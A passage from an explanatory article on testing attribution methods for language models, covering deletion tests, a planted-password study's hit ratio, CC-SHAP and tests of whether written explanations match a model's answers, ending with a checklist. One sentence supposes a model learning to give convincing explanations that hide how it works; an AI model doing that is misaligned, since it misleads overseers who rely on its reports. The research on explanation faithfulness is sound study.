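Deletion tests favour methods based on removal. The first step measures the effect of removing the top-ranked word, so no ranking can do better at that step than one based on removal effects. In the flight question, "B." has the largest Shapley value and removing it changes the score by 2.00, but removing "or" changes it by 3.06. The Shapley values would do worse at this step although they contain no error. The same bias probably helped ContextCite, which fits its credits to removals, in the earlier comparison with TokenShapley.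 Both kinds of test also use incomplete prompts, so unnatural text is a problem for them too.

Another approach is to plant the answer in a known place. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid an invented password in a long passage of unrelated text and asked the model for it at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they applied seven attribution methods, mainly to Llama 2 7B. One was based on Shapley values, and others used attention or the model's gradients, which measure its response to tiny changes in the input. The hit ratio is the fraction of all credit that a method gives to the opening instructions, the sentence with the password and the final question.

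Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the credit went to the unrelated text. The hit ratio dropped sharply beyond about 1,000 tokens, and beyond 2,000 several methods spread credit almost evenly over all tokens. In one example, much of the misplaced credit went to common function words and punctuation.

This is a serious warning about long prompts, but the hit ratio exaggerates the decline because it depends on the number of tokens. Suppose 50 tokens matter and a method gives each of them ten times as much credit as any other token. The hit ratio is 34% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 11% in one of 4,000, even though the method separates the two groups equally well in both.

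Zhang and colleagues also assume that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. The text contains no information about the password, but it could still change the probability that the model gives the right password, as blank lines changed the models' answers about flights. If it does, some of the credit it receives is correct. Removing or replacing the text and measuring the change in probability would test the assumption.

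They propose their own method, which adds an adjustable boost to the attention each token receives and looks for the smallest boosts that make the answer most likely. It scored 10 to 30% better across their tasks. The idea came from a prompt with three conflicting passwords, where the model was most likely to answer with the first. Boosting attention to the second raised its probability from about 14% to about 40%, making it the model's answer. This shows that attention can control the answer, but not that the unboosted model relied on the tokens that receive the largest boosts.

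### Comparing an answer with its explanation

The claim that a model reasoned from a particular word is the hardest to test. If a simulated customer chooses Flight A and explains that it is cheaper, a high credit for "$200" is consistent with that explanation, but the price could have affected the answer in some other way.

CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, is high when the same input words drive a model's answer and its explanation. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for a truthful explanation. A model might use separate internal processes to choose an answer and to justify it, and both could respond to the same words. It could also have learned to produce convincing explanations that hide how it works.

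The flight question gives a reason to doubt that agreement is necessary. The answer is a single letter, so the instruction that names the letters gets much of the credit. A sentence about why the flight is better would depend more on the prices and times. CC-SHAP could then be low for a truthful explanation because choosing a letter and writing a sentence are different tasks.

Other tests change the input or the model's written reasoning and check whether the output responds as it should. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of them on the same 100 problems about whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the percentage of cases that passed.

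| Test | To pass | Llama 2 7B | Its chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words into the problem | The answer stays the same or the explanation mentions the words | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Suggest an answer | The answer stays the same or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | 57 | 27 | 0 |
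| Add a mistake to the reasoning | The answer changes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The test results differ too much for the tests to be measuring one property. The chat version of Llama 2 7B does better than the base version on two tests and worse on four. GPT-2, a much weaker model, gets a perfect score or zero on five of the six. It hardly reacts to the changes, so it passes when the answer should stay the same and fails when the answer should change.

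CC-SHAP doesn't require editing the input, so it can still detect differences in a model whose answers don't change when the input is edited. Among the existing tests, it agreed most often with the one that inserts words. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than their base versions, while model size had no clear effect. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the other tests, like their own, measure only self-consistency. Showing that an explanation is true would require evidence about the internal process that produced the answer.

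### A checklist for published attributions

- Find the score, the pieces and the baseline. Without all three, the credits have no definite meaning.
- Divide the number of highlighted pieces by the total number of pieces. This gives the share they would hold if all credits were equal.
- Compare each credit with its standard error and with the error in the model's scores.
- Look for the alone effect and the removal effect beside each Shapley value, especially when the value is close to zero.
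- Check whether the authors changed the important words in complete prompts, and whether the answer moved as the credits suggest.
- See how many wordings, questions and models the attribution covers, and whether the authors chose them before seeing the results.
- If the authors claim that the model reasoned from a word, look for evidence beyond the credits, such as experiments that change the model's internal activations.
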